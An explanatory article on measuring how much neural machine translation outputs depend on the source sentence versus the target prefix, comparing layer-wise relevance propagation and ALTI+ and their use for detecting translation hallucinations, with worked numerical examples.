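# Measuring how much a machine translation relies on its source: contribution analysis and hallucination detection

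## The two inputs to every translated word, and translations that leave the source

Neural machine translation uses a single neural network trained on large collections of sentences paired with their translations. The network writes a translation one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It chooses each token based on two inputs: the source, which is the sentence to translate, and the target prefix, which is the part of the translation it has already written. The source supplies the meaning, while the prefix keeps the output grammatical and shows how far the translation has got.

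The source contribution of a token is the share of its prediction, between 0 and 1, that a measuring method assigns to all source tokens together. The rest is the prefix contribution. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020) made the first explicit measurements of this split in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*. Much of the interest in it comes from hallucination, a rare but damaging failure in which the network produces a translation unrelated to the source. Researchers had long suspected that the network stops using the source when it hallucinates. If so, a low source contribution should reveal a hallucination without a reference translation or a second model.

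### How a Transformer writes a translation

Early translation networks had an encoder, which compressed the source sentence into one vector, and a decoder, which generated the translation from that vector. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) removed this bottleneck with attention. Their encoder keeps one vector per source word, and their decoder computes a new weighted sum of these vectors for each word it writes. The Transformer, the architecture used in most of the later measurements, keeps the encoder and decoder and builds both from attention layers.

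Take the German sentence "Schaue um dich herum." and its translation "Look around you.", a pair from Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, and suppose that each word is one token. With the full stop and a marker for the end of the sentence, the source has six tokens. The encoder reads them all at once and returns six vectors, each of which already mixes in information from its neighbours. The decoder begins with nothing but a start marker. It assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, "Look" comes out on top, and "Look" joins the prefix. The decoder then runs again with the longer prefix and produces "around", then "you", then the full stop, then the end marker. The probability of the whole translation $y$ given the source $x$ is the product of the steps:

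$$P(y \mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(y_t \mid y_{<t},\,x)$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the prefix at step $t$. Most systems use beam search, which keeps several candidate prefixes at once and drops the least probable ones at each step.

The two inputs meet inside each decoder layer. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, write the layer out in a form that makes the meeting point visible. Self-attention comes first. It gives every prefix token a weight, transforms each token's vector with learned matrices, and adds up the weighted results. A residual connection then adds back the vector that entered the block, and layer normalization rescales the sum. Call the outcome $s_t$. Cross-attention repeats the operation on the encoder's vectors $e_1,\dots,e_J$:

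$$\tilde{y}_t=\mathrm{LN}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{J}F_t(e_j)+b+s_t\Big)$$

$F_t(e_j)$ is the vector of source token $j$ after the learned matrices have transformed it and the attention weight has scaled it, and $b$ is a constant bias. The source enters through the sum over $j$, and the prefix enters through $s_t$, along the residual connection. Layer normalization (LN) subtracts the mean of the vector's components, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. The division matters for measurement because doubling every term in the bracket would leave the output unchanged. Only the size and direction of the source part relative to the prefix part affect the output.

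This separation is clean only in the first layer. From the second layer on, $s_t$ already contains source information from the first layer's cross-attention. A usable measure therefore has to trace the shares back through every decoder layer and the encoder to the input tokens.

### What counts as a hallucination

Most contribution studies now use the definition of hallucination from Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*. They trained a standard German–English Transformer on news-translation data, ran it on held-out sentences, and asked professional translators to label 3,415 of the outputs. They define a hallucination as a translation that is detached from the source, meaning it has content that the source does not support, and they distinguish three types.

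| Type | Source, in English | Output | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillatory: erroneous repetition of words or phrases | If the underlying rules make a compromise impossible, one speaks of aporia. | "Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia." | 86 |
| Strongly detached: a large part lacks support | In Stockholm above all, bus and underground tickets cost too much. | "The hotel is located in the centre of Stockholm, close to the train station." | 90 |
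| Fully detached: nothing has support | Move into the rooms, open the windows with a view, breathe deeply, marvel. | "The staff were very friendly and helpful." | 118 |

An oscillatory output can be detached from the source to any degree, but Guerreiro and colleagues had too few examples to split the class further. The three types total 294 cases, alongside 1,073 less severe errors and 2,048 correct translations. In *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022) count 323 hallucinations and 1,044 less severe errors in the same data. Both papers report the same number of correct translations, so the difference is 29 outputs counted as less severe errors in the first paper and hallucinations in the second. Translators could give one output several labels, which may explain the difference.

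A translation can be wrong without being a hallucination. One of the systems that Koehn and Knowles examined translated a German clause about police closing in on a man as "police stabbed him". The output is fluent and seriously misleading, but it is still an attempt to translate the source, with one verb wrong. Guerreiro and colleagues also don't count wrong names and dates as hallucinations, or omissions, where source content is missing from the translation. A version of the Stockholm sentence that dropped the underground would be incomplete, but it would invent nothing. The 2018 paper that introduced the term to the field had counted some overly short outputs and some copies of the source as hallucinations. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, excluded both.

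Raunak and colleagues also distinguished hallucinations that arise in ordinary translation from those that appear when someone disturbs the input. Natural hallucinations are scarce. Earlier studies found them in 0.2 to 2% of translations within the training domain, and the rate in the labelled German–English data is 9% because that data came from a deliberate search for bad outputs. Induced hallucinations are easier to collect, and researchers usually identify them by a drop in translation quality. Ferrando and colleagues inserted an unknown-word token into the target prefix and counted a hallucination when the translation's BLEU score, a 0-to-100 measure of word overlap with a reference translation, fell from at least 20 to at most 3. A collapse in quality is not quite the same as detachment from the source, as Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues acknowledge about their own similar procedure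 in *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023). Results on induced hallucinations may not apply to natural ones.

Some papers on large language models that translate on request broaden the terminology further. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026) prefers "overgeneration" as a more general term, and *Finding the Translation Switch* (2026) counts refusals and output in the wrong language as hallucinations. These are failures, but a faithful translation into the wrong language can depend on the source as heavily as a correct one, so source contribution is a poor measure of the wider category.

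### The suspicion that the source drops out

One hypothesis is that when a decoder hallucinates, it makes little use of the encoder's output and continues its own text, as would a language model, a network that predicts the next token from the preceding text alone. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) calls this the Low Source Contribution Hypothesis.

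"Detached" has two meanings here. It can describe the output, which a translator can judge by reading both sentences, or the network's computation while it wrote that output, which Guerreiro and colleagues state they did not measure. Their example of the hotel in Stockholm shows how an output could be detached even though the network used the source. The output is badly wrong, but the city's name presumably came from the source. Perhaps the sentence about a hotel near a station did too, through an association in the training data between Stockholm, public transport and travel reviews.

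The idea developed in stages. Koehn and Knowles trained a German–English system, an attention-based network of the kind used before the Transformer, on each of five domains (law, medicine, computing, the Koran and film subtitles) and tested each system on all five. The computing system translated the subtitle sentence "Schaue um dich herum." as "Switches to paused.", and the Koran system translated it as "Take heed of your own souls." Older phrase-based systems, which assemble translations from stored fragments, also did badly outside their domain, but their failures were easier to see. The medical one, for example, left "Schaue" and "dich" in German. On legal text, the medical network scored 3.9 BLEU, against 10.2 for its phrase-based counterpart. Koehn and Knowles concluded that the networks gave up adequacy for fluency, which is a description of the output. They did not measure how much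 the networks used the source or spell out a mechanism, although later papers cite them for the claim that the decoder ignores the encoder.

*Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018, usually cited as Lee et al.) gave hallucination its name and described it as output untethered from the source. The researchers developed a way to provoke hallucinations and provided the first evidence from inside the network, reporting that hallucinating networks show signatures in the attention matrix and in the stability of the decoder.

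Wang and Sennrich (2020) proposed a possible cause of hallucination in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*. In standard training the prefix always comes from the correct human translation, but in use it is the network's own output so far, including any mistakes. This mismatch is called exposure bias, and Wang and Sennrich suspected that it makes a network rely too much on its prefix. Their German–English system, trained on medical text, hallucinated in 1–2% of in-domain sentences and 33–35% of out-of-domain ones. They then compared the probability that the network gave, at each step, to the correct translation and to a "distractor", a random medical sentence of the same length. On out-of-domain input, the correct translation was clearly more probable only in the first few steps. After that the two were about equally probable, so a translation that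 started wrong would hardly be penalized in later steps.

Two further results fit the same explanation. Wang and Sennrich fine-tuned the network with Minimum Risk Training, which avoids the mismatch by scoring whole translations sampled from the network. The rate of out-of-domain hallucinations fell from 35% to 29% in one configuration and from 33% to 26% in the other. Widening the beam from 4 candidates to 50 raised the rate from 33% to 39% in the ordinary system of the second configuration, as one would expect if more bad openings survive the early steps and are not penalized later.

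This is decent but indirect evidence that the prefix matters too much in hallucinating systems. The probability of an output token does not show which input produced it, and Wang and Sennrich write only that the gain from Minimum Risk Training is "presumably" due to a heavier reliance on the source. Direct evidence requires measuring how much the source and the prefix each contribute, which Voita and colleagues set out to do.

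### Why attention weights do not settle it

Cross-attention assigns a weight to every source token, but these weights do not always show which source word a target word translates. Bahdanau and colleagues interpreted them as a soft alignment, roughly the probability that a given source word gave rise to a given target word, and their English–French examples look convincing. Koehn and Knowles checked this interpretation against a conventional word aligner. In five of six translation directions, the most heavily weighted source word agreed with the aligner 72 to 78% of the time. For German to English, the figure was 14.9%, with the attention apparently shifted by one position, but the translations were still good.

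Cross-attention weights are even less suited to measuring how much the source contributes in total. They sum to 1 over the source tokens at every step, regardless of what arrives through the residual connection, so their total is the same whether the decoder depends on the source for nearly everything or barely uses it. They also don't reflect the size of the vectors they multiply. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) identified this omission and proposed measuring the length of the weighted vector instead.

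An example with invented numbers illustrates both points. Suppose that "herum" gets a weight of 0.8 and has a transformed vector of length 0.1, while "dich" gets a weight of 0.2 and has a transformed vector of length 2. The weighted vectors then have lengths 0.08 and 0.4, so the token with a quarter of the weight contributes five times as much. If the residual vector $s_t$ has length 5, it is more than ten times as long as either weighted vector, which a plot of attention weights would not show. This makes it less surprising that attention concentrated on the end-of-sentence token, long thought to be a sign of hallucination, mostly accompanied correct translations in the data of Guerreiro and colleagues.

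### Two measures for judging a detector

A detector gives each translation a score, and somebody has to decide how well the scores separate hallucinations from the rest. Dale and colleagues use two measures for this, ROC AUC and precision at 90% recall. Suppose that a detector uses source contribution, with low values suspicious, and that ten translations include three hallucinations (the figures are again invented):

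| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source contribution | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Hallucination? | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no | no | no | no | no |

ROC AUC is the probability that the detector ranks a random hallucination as worse than a random good translation. It doesn't depend on a threshold. Three hallucinations and seven good translations make 21 pairs. The first two hallucinations score below all seven good translations, which gives 14 correctly ordered pairs, and the third scores below five of them, which gives 5 more. The AUC is therefore 19/21, or about 0.90. Random guessing would give 0.5.

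Precision at 90% recall does depend on a threshold. Recall is the share of hallucinations that the detector catches, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. This sample has three hallucinations, and catching two gives 67% recall, so reaching 90% means catching all three. That requires raising the threshold to 0.49, where the detector flags five translations. Three of those flags are correct, so precision is 60%.

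The second measure depends on how common hallucinations are. If each good translation in the table were replaced with a hundred others that have the same score, ROC AUC would still be 19/21, but the same threshold would flag 200 good translations along with the three bad ones, and precision would drop to about 1.5%. Dale and colleagues count 9.5% of the labelled German–English data as hallucinations, so a detector that flagged translations at random would have a precision of about 9.5% there. Ordinary traffic contains far fewer hallucinations, and its good translations are less suspicious on average than those in the labelled data, which was assembled from the worst scores of ten detection methods. Precision on this data is a fair way to compare detectors, but it does not predict the share of false alarms in a working system.

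## Computing contributions with relevance propagation

Voita and colleagues measured source contribution by adapting layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which computer-vision researchers developed in 2015 to find which pixels contributed to an image classifier's prediction. LRP takes a network's score for an output and passes it back through the layers, splitting it at each one, until each input receives a share, called its relevance. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) had already applied LRP to a translation Transformer, but only to rank the encoder's attention heads (the parallel attention units within a layer), so the propagation stopped inside the encoder. Voita and colleagues continued it back to the source and target input tokens.

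### From the output score back to the tokens

Take "Schaue um dich herum." again, at the step where the network has written "Look around" and must choose the next token. The decoder computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary. This is a raw score, which a softmax turns into a probability by exponentiating all the scores and dividing each by their sum. Suppose that "you" has the highest logit. The calculation then runs as follows:

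1. The logit of "you" becomes the total relevance. Voita and colleagues set it to 1, because they need only the shares.
2. The relevance passes back through the decoder, starting at the top layer. In every layer, part of it leaves the decoder at cross-attention and "leaks" to the encoder.
3. The leaked relevance from all decoder layers passes back through the encoder to the source tokens.
4. Each token enters the network as a vector with hundreds of components, or neurons. The token's contribution is the sum of their relevances.

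Adding up the tokens on each side gives the two quantities of interest at step $t$:

$$R_t(\text{source})=\sum_i R_t(x_i),\qquad R_t(\text{prefix})=\sum_{j<t}R_t(y_j),\qquad R_t(\text{source})+R_t(\text{prefix})=1$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a two-layer decoder leaks 0.3 of the relevance to the encoder from its upper layer and 0.2 from its lower layer. The source contribution is then 0.5, and the remaining 0.5 reaches "Look" and "around". The encoder pass only divides the source's 0.5 among "Schaue", "um", "dich" and the other source tokens. Anyone who needs just the total could skip it, provided the encoder's rules neither lose nor add relevance.

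At the first step there is no prefix, so the source contribution is 1 by definition, and Voita and colleagues start their plots at the second token. Including the first token in an average would make short translations look more dependent on the source than long ones. The method explains the token that the network ranks first, which can differ from the token in the translation when the prefix comes from a human translation or when beam search is used. Anyone scoring a finished translation therefore has to choose which token's logit to explain and should report the choice.

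### How one neuron divides its relevance

Let $R_j$ be the relevance of neuron $j$. LRP sends a share $v_{ij}$ of it to each input neuron $i$, and the relevance of $i$ is the sum of everything it receives:

$$R_i=\sum_j v_{ij}R_j,\qquad \sum_i v_{ij}=1$$

Versions of LRP differ in how they set the shares. In a linear layer, input $i$ adds the term $z_{ij}=x_iw_{ij}$ to neuron $j$, where $x_i$ is the input's value and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the connection. Voita and colleagues use the alpha-beta rule, which handles positive and negative terms separately:

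$$v_{ij}=\alpha\,\frac{z_{ij}^{+}}{z_j^{+}}+\beta\,\frac{z_{ij}^{-}}{z_j^{-}},\qquad \alpha+\beta=1$$

Here $z_{ij}^{+}$ is the term if it is positive and zero otherwise, $z_{ij}^{-}$ is the same for negative terms, and $z_j^{+}$ and $z_j^{-}$ are their sums over all inputs. A bias is added to the sum that matches its sign, so it takes a share of the relevance that no input receives. Relevance passes unchanged through activation functions that act on one neuron at a time.

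Suppose a neuron receives +2 from the source, +1 from one prefix token and −1 from another, with no bias. For comparison, the table adds a third rule, the epsilon rule, which earlier LRP studies of translation used. It divides each term by the sum of all the terms, here 2, plus a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

| Rule | Source (+2) | First prefix token (+1) | Second prefix token (−1) | Source contribution |
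|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1, β = 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| α = β = 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Epsilon | 1 | 1/2 | −1/2 | 1 |

Setting α = β = 1/2 splits half of the relevance between the positive terms in the ratio 2 to 1 and gives the other half to the only negative term. The same neuron can therefore have a source contribution of 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

Voita and colleagues chose α = 1, β = 0. They explain in a footnote that α = β = 1/2 did not give reasonable patterns in heatmaps of the contributions from preliminary experiments. This is weak support for a choice that can double the result. A heatmap looks reasonable when it matches what a person expects, such as a high contribution from "dich" to "you", but the network may not work that way. A sensible pattern across individual tokens also doesn't show that the total for the source is right.

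The choice discards every term that lowers a neuron's value. In the example, the second prefix token lowers the neuron's value from 3 to 2, but the token's contribution is zero.

A less obvious problem is that the rule ignores the sign of the neuron's value. Suppose the source adds −4 and the prefix adds +1, so the neuron's value is −3, and a negative weight in the next layer turns this into support for "you". The support comes from the source, but α = 1 sends all the relevance to the prefix, because only the prefix's term is positive. Networks whose neurons are never negative avoid this problem, but the vectors in a Transformer have components of both signs. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024), a later extension of LRP to attention, describes a more general rule that favours the negative terms when the neuron's value is negative.

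### Softmax, layer normalization and residual connections

The alpha-beta rule needs one term per input. Softmax and layer normalization do not supply such terms, because each output depends on all the inputs together in a nonlinear way. Voita and colleagues obtain the terms from a first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces a function with a linear approximation. With zero as the reference point and $n$ inputs, the term is

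$$z_{ij}=\frac{1}{n}f_j(0)+x_i\,\frac{\partial f_j}{\partial x_i}(x)$$

The first part divides the function's value at zero equally among the inputs. The second multiplies each input by the function's slope at the actual input. The resulting terms then go into the alpha-beta rule.

The same rule applies to residual connections, where the two terms are the two numbers being added. In cross-attention, this step divides relevance directly between the source and the prefix, one component at a time. If the attention block adds 0.5 to a component and the residual connection carries 1.5, the block gets a quarter of the relevance. If the block adds −0.5 instead, it gets none with α = 1.

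Softmax turns attention scores of 2 and 0 into weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If both scores were zero, each weight would be 0.5. For the first weight, this 0.5 is split equally between the two scores, so each starts with a term of 0.25. The slope part adds 0.21 for the first score and nothing for the second, whose value is zero. The terms are then 0.46 and 0.25, so the second score receives 35% of the relevance. The terms add up to 0.71 rather than 0.88 because the expansion is an approximation.

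Without its learned scale and shift, layer normalization turns the vector (2, 1, 0) into about (1.22, 0, −1.22). The three terms for the first output, each an input times its slope, are +0.41, −0.41 and 0. They sum to zero even though the output is 1.22, because multiplying the whole vector by a positive constant leaves the output unchanged. With α = 1, the negative term drops out and the first input component gets all of this output's relevance.

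### What a sum of one guarantees

Because the shares at every split sum to one, the token relevances should add up to the logit where propagation starts. This conservation rule lets Voita and colleagues express the source and prefix contributions as proportions of a total, which puts predictions with very different logits on the same scale. Many other measures of importance have no fixed total. For example, removing the source might ruin a prediction, and removing the prefix might ruin it too, so the two effects cannot be read as parts of a whole.

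The rule holds across all tokens together but not within each decoder layer, because relevance leaks to the encoder. Tourni and Wijaya (2023) make the same distinction when they reuse the method in *An Empirical study of Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation*. Biases also receive some of the relevance. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that the token relevances equal the logit exactly only if all the biases are zero. Setting the biases to zero is therefore a useful test of an implementation.

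Conserving total relevance does not guarantee that it is divided correctly among the tokens. For example, a rule that gave every token an equal share of every prediction would conserve relevance but be useless. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that under some LRP rules, even an input with no effect on the output can receive relevance.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two networks compute the same function but assign different relevance to its inputs. The function is $x_1x_2x_3$, which equals 24 at the inputs 2, 3 and 4. If each multiplication splits its relevance equally between its two factors, a network that computes $(x_1x_2)x_3$ assigns 6, 6 and 12 to the three inputs, while one that computes $x_1(x_2x_3)$ assigns 12, 6 and 6. If $x_1$ came from the source and the others from the prefix,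 the source contribution would be 1/4 in the first network and 1/2 in the second.

Voita and colleagues also compute the proportion for the top logit alone. A single logit does not explain why "you" was more probable than "yourself", because the source may have raised both logits equally, and adding the same constant to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Arras and colleagues avoid this problem in their own experiments by explaining the difference between two logits.

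### Whether the rules suit a Transformer

Attention and layer normalization cause most of the trouble. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, analysed Gradient × Input, a simple method that multiplies each input by the slope of the output and that can serve as a set of LRP rules. They proved that it breaks conservation in both places. In attention, the input vectors affect the output directly and also through the attention weights, which leaves an extra term in the total. For layer normalization they derived

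$$\sum_i R(x_i)=\Big(1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\epsilon+\mathrm{Var}[x]}\Big)\sum_j R(y_j)$$

where $x$ is the input, $y$ is the output and $\epsilon$ is a small constant in the denominator of the normalization. With a variance of 1 and an $\epsilon$ of one millionth, only about a millionth of the relevance gets through.

Their remedy is to treat the attention weights and the divisor in layer normalization as constants, which makes both operations linear. To test it, they blanked out movie reviews and restored the words in order of relevance, measuring how quickly a sentiment classifier regained confidence in the correct answer. On one standard dataset, the remedy raised the score from 0.847 to 0.908. Holding only the divisor constant gave 0.907, and holding only the attention weights constant gave 0.855, so layer normalization was the more serious problem in that test.

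These proofs do not carry over directly to the method of Voita and colleagues. The terms in the (2, 1, 0) example cancel as Ali and colleagues' formula predicts, but the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 drops the negative term and rescales the rest, so it preserves relevance. However, the rule then divides relevance using only the positive terms of a sum that totals zero, which is hard to defend as a description of what the layer did.

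Achtibat and colleagues argue that the method's treatment of softmax and layer normalization is numerically unstable, because an input whose value is zero can receive relevance, as the second attention score did above. A rule that then divides by that value produces very large numbers. They show this on the language model Llama 2-7B, where token relevances reached about $10^{15}$ in magnitude, compared with about 4 under their own rules. They also left the method out of their benchmarks because it was unstable in preliminary experiments.

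The published heatmap does not show the complete method failing, because Achtibat and colleagues changed only the softmax rule and kept their own rules everywhere else, including the epsilon rule. That rule divides by a neuron's total, which can be close to zero when large positive and negative terms cancel, so relevance can explode. With α = 1, the divisor is the sum of the positive terms alone, so every share lies between 0 and 1 and relevance cannot explode in this way. The preliminary experiments may have run into some other problem.

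Their objection about matrix products is stronger. An attention block computes attention weights from the product of two sets of vectors, queries and keys, then multiplies the weights by a third set, the values. Voita and colleagues treat these products as linear. A rule that assigns relevance to the values with the weights held fixed, and then to the weights with the values held fixed, gives each the full amount, so the total doubles. Achtibat and colleagues give each half. Arras and colleagues add that Voita and colleagues restore conservation artificially, by normalizing the relevances afterwards.

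This affects the source contribution directly. In cross-attention, the keys and values come from the source, but the queries come from the decoder and carry information about the prefix. Suppose that in a single layer, 0.4 of the relevance enters the attention block, 0.6 follows the residual connection, and softmax passes on all the relevance it receives.

| Treatment of attention | Source receives | Prefix receives | Source contribution |
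|---|---|---|---|
| Weights held constant | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.40 |
| Each product splits its relevance in half | 0.2 + 0.1 | 0.1 + 0.6 | 0.30 |
| Each product doubles its relevance, with normalization only at the end | 0.4 + 0.4 | 0.4 + 0.6 | 0.44 |

Normalizing immediately after each product would turn the third row into the second. Implementation details that papers seldom discuss can therefore change the result by a third or more.

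The first two rows also reflect a disagreement about what to measure. Holding the attention weights constant gives the queries no relevance, so the prefix gets no credit for directing attention to "dich" rather than "herum". That seems wrong if the aim is to compare the prefix with the source, which is some reason to prefer Voita and colleagues' decision to propagate relevance through the weights.

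Experiments have not settled which treatment is better. Achtibat et al. measured how often the most relevant token lay inside the correct answer to a reading-comprehension question. Their AttnLRP rules scored 0.96 against 0.50 for constant weights on Mixtral 8x7b, a decoder-only model. On Flan-T5-XL, which has an encoder and a decoder like a translation network, the scores were 0.94 and 0.91. You et al. compared relevance with the change in output after masking each token in the classifier BERT. On short movie reviews, the correlation was 0.52 with constant weights and 0.22 with AttnLRP, but on longer reviews the two were almost equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. Masking is an imperfect test because it gives the network sentences unlike those it was trained on.

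Arras and colleagues tested whether the methods identify the subject that determines a verb's form, scoring each method by the average of one divided by the subject's rank. Constant weights scored higher than AttnLRP on the small GPT-2 model (0.71 versus 0.63) but lower on Llama-3.2-1B (0.53 versus 0.81), and they could not explain the reversal.

Newer work has not settled on one treatment of attention either. *Playing the network backward* (2026) describes both treatments as current. *HiLRP* (2026), a method for image Transformers, holds the attention weights and the normalization divisor fixed and adds a running check on conservation. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) selects the rules for each architecture by testing them. In one biological model, switching between the two treatments barely changed the ranking of the inputs, with correlations of 0.999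 and 0.946. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues instead that existing rules overlook the relevance of position encodings, which mark each token's position in the sequence. Where a network adds these encodings to the token vectors at the input, a source–prefix comparison can count each position's relevance with that of its token.

None of these comparisons includes the method of Voita and colleagues, and none tests the split between source and prefix. The method's absolute values therefore deserve little trust. A source contribution of 0.6, for example, does not establish that the source accounted for 60% of the prediction. Differences between values computed with the same rules on the same network are more reliable, because some of the distortion should affect both values equally. Voita and colleagues mostly use the method for such comparisons, averaging over 1,000 sentence pairs of equal length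 to compare kinds of prefix, amounts of training data and stages of training. The distortion won't cancel if it changes with the condition being compared, for example if hallucinations have unusually flat attention. Other papers have reused the rules, including *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, which keeps α = 1. This reuse makes results easier to compare but does not validate the rules.

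### Computing cost

Explaining one predicted token takes one forward pass and one backward pass through the network. A single forward pass over the finished translation can serve all its tokens, but each token has its own logit, so every token after the first needs its own backward pass. One of the length pairs that Voita and colleagues used was a source of 20 tokens and a translation of 23, which requires 22 backward passes.

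Achtibat and colleagues contrast LRP, which needs a constant amount of computation per explanation, with masking, which needs more as the number of tokens grows. LRP's advantage is smaller for a whole translation. If the translation stays fixed, one run with a masked token shows the effect on every later prediction, so masking each source and prefix token once takes 42 forward passes. LRP also needs more memory, because it uses values from the forward pass. If some of these values are recomputed instead of stored, memory grows only with the square root of the number of layers.

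The rules of Ali and colleagues are the simplest to implement. If the code treats the attention weights and the normalization divisor as constants, Gradient × Input gives the LRP result, usually in less time than unmodified Gradient × Input takes. Arras and colleagues extended this method to AttnLRP and measured speedups of 1.5 to 2 times over the original software. That software is the public library LXT, and its documentation, *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation eXplains Transformers*, also describes the explicit version of the rules as slow.

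The trick does not cover the alpha-beta rule, which also has to sum positive and negative terms separately in every linear layer. Voita and colleagues have released code for the rule, and they mention in their acknowledgments an error in the first version. Anyone using an old copy should replace it before comparing numbers with the paper.

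## Computing contributions with ALTI+

Ferrando and colleagues developed ALTI+ to estimate the same two shares as LRP without a backward pass. At each attention block, ALTI+ estimates how much of the output vector came from each input vector, and then multiplies these estimates through the layers. It extends ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions), which Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022) introduced in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* for encoder-only models such as BERT.

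### Rewriting an attention block as a sum of vectors

The output of cross-attention is the layer-normalized sum of the weighted source vectors, a bias and the residual vector $s_t$. To divide the output among these terms, ALTI+ takes the standard deviation used in the normalization from the completed forward pass and treats it as a constant, as Ali and colleagues do in their LRP rules. The rest of the normalization is linear apart from a constant shift, so it can act on each term separately:

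$$\tilde{y}_t=\sum_{j=1}^{J}T_t(e_j)+T_t(s_t)+\varepsilon$$

$T_t(e_j)$ is the vector that source token $j$ adds to the output, $T_t(s_t)$ is the vector that the residual connection adds, and $\varepsilon$ collects the biases. The equation is exact for the forward pass that produced the attention weights and the standard deviation. It can't be used to predict the output for a different source, because both would change.

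Self-attention has the same form. Its residual connection carries the current position's own vector, so ALTI+ adds that vector to the current token's term instead of treating it as a separate input.

These formulas apply to networks that normalize after adding the residual, as the original Transformer does. Many newer networks normalize before each block. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) derives the decomposition for these networks.

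### Scoring each vector by its distance to the output

ALTI+ scores each vector in the sum by how close it lies to the output. It uses the Manhattan distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between components. The Manhattan length of a vector, written $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$, is its distance from zero. If $T_k$ is the vector that input $k$ adds, its contribution is

$$c_k=\frac{\max\big(0,\ \lVert\tilde{y}_t\rVert_1-\lVert\tilde{y}_t-T_k\rVert_1\big)}{\sum_m \max\big(0,\ \lVert\tilde{y}_t\rVert_1-\lVert\tilde{y}_t-T_m\rVert_1\big)}$$

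A vector identical to the output scores the output's length, and a vector of zeros scores zero. A vector farther from the output than the zero vector would have a negative score, which the formula clips to zero. Dividing by the sum of the scores makes the contributions add up to 1. The biases also help determine the output, but the formula assigns them no contribution.

We can return to "Schaue um dich herum.", at the step after "Look around", with invented numbers. Suppose vectors have two components, there is no bias, and only two source tokens matter. The output is (3, 1), which has a length of 4.

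| Input | Vector | Distance to output | Score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual (prefix) | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| "dich" | (1, 0.5) | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.375 |
| "um" | (0, 0.5) | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 |

The source contribution in this block is 0.375 + 0.125 = 0.5.

A component of a vector that has the same sign as the output's component adds its size to the score, up to the size of the output's component, and any excess is subtracted. A component with the opposite sign subtracts its full size. In the table, no component is larger than the output's or has the opposite sign, so each score is the vector's length. The LRP rule with α = 1 would give the same three contributions if the two output components had relevances of 3 and 1.

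The methods give different results when vectors cancel. Suppose that the residual is (4, 0) and a single source token adds (−1, 1), which again gives (3, 1). The residual is at a distance of 2 from the output and scores 2. The source vector is at a distance of 4, so ALTI+ gives the source a contribution of 0, although the output would have been (4, 0) without it. With relevances of 3 and 1, the LRP rule gives the source 1/4, because the source supplied all of the second component. Neither method counts the source's effect on the first component, which it lowered from 4 to 3.

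Clipping also makes the total source contribution depend on how many tokens the source has. Suppose the residual is (3, 0) and the source adds a total of (0, 1). If this comes from one token, that token's contribution is 0.25. If it comes from two tokens that add (1, 1) and (−1, 0), ALTI+ clips the second one and gives the first a contribution of 0.4. A tokenizer that cuts words into more pieces could therefore change the source contribution even if the network computed the same output. Voita and colleagues' version of LRP avoids this at the residual connection, because it compares the residual with the attention block's whole output. The size of this effect in real networks, whose vectors have hundreds of components, is an open question.

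Goro Kobayashi and colleagues had earlier used the same decomposition but scored each vector by its Euclidean length. In the ALTI paper, Ferrando and colleagues give two reasons for changing this measure. First, length ignores direction, so a long vector that opposes the output would count as a large contribution. Second, a few components of a Transformer's vectors have disproportionately large values, which dominate any measure that squares them.

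They tested both changes by deleting the words each method ranked highest and measuring how far a sentiment classifier's confidence fell. With BERT on short movie reviews, the average drop was 0.134 for Euclidean length, 0.300 for Euclidean distance and 0.317 for Manhattan distance. With RoBERTa, a related model, the drops were 0.168, 0.230 and 0.269. Replacing length with distance produced most of the gain for both models.

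### Joining the two attention blocks of a decoder layer

A decoder layer has a self-attention block followed by a cross-attention block. The table above describes the cross-attention block, and its residual entry of 0.5 stands for the whole prefix. To divide that entry among the prefix tokens, ALTI+ applies the same scoring to the self-attention block and multiplies the results by 0.5.

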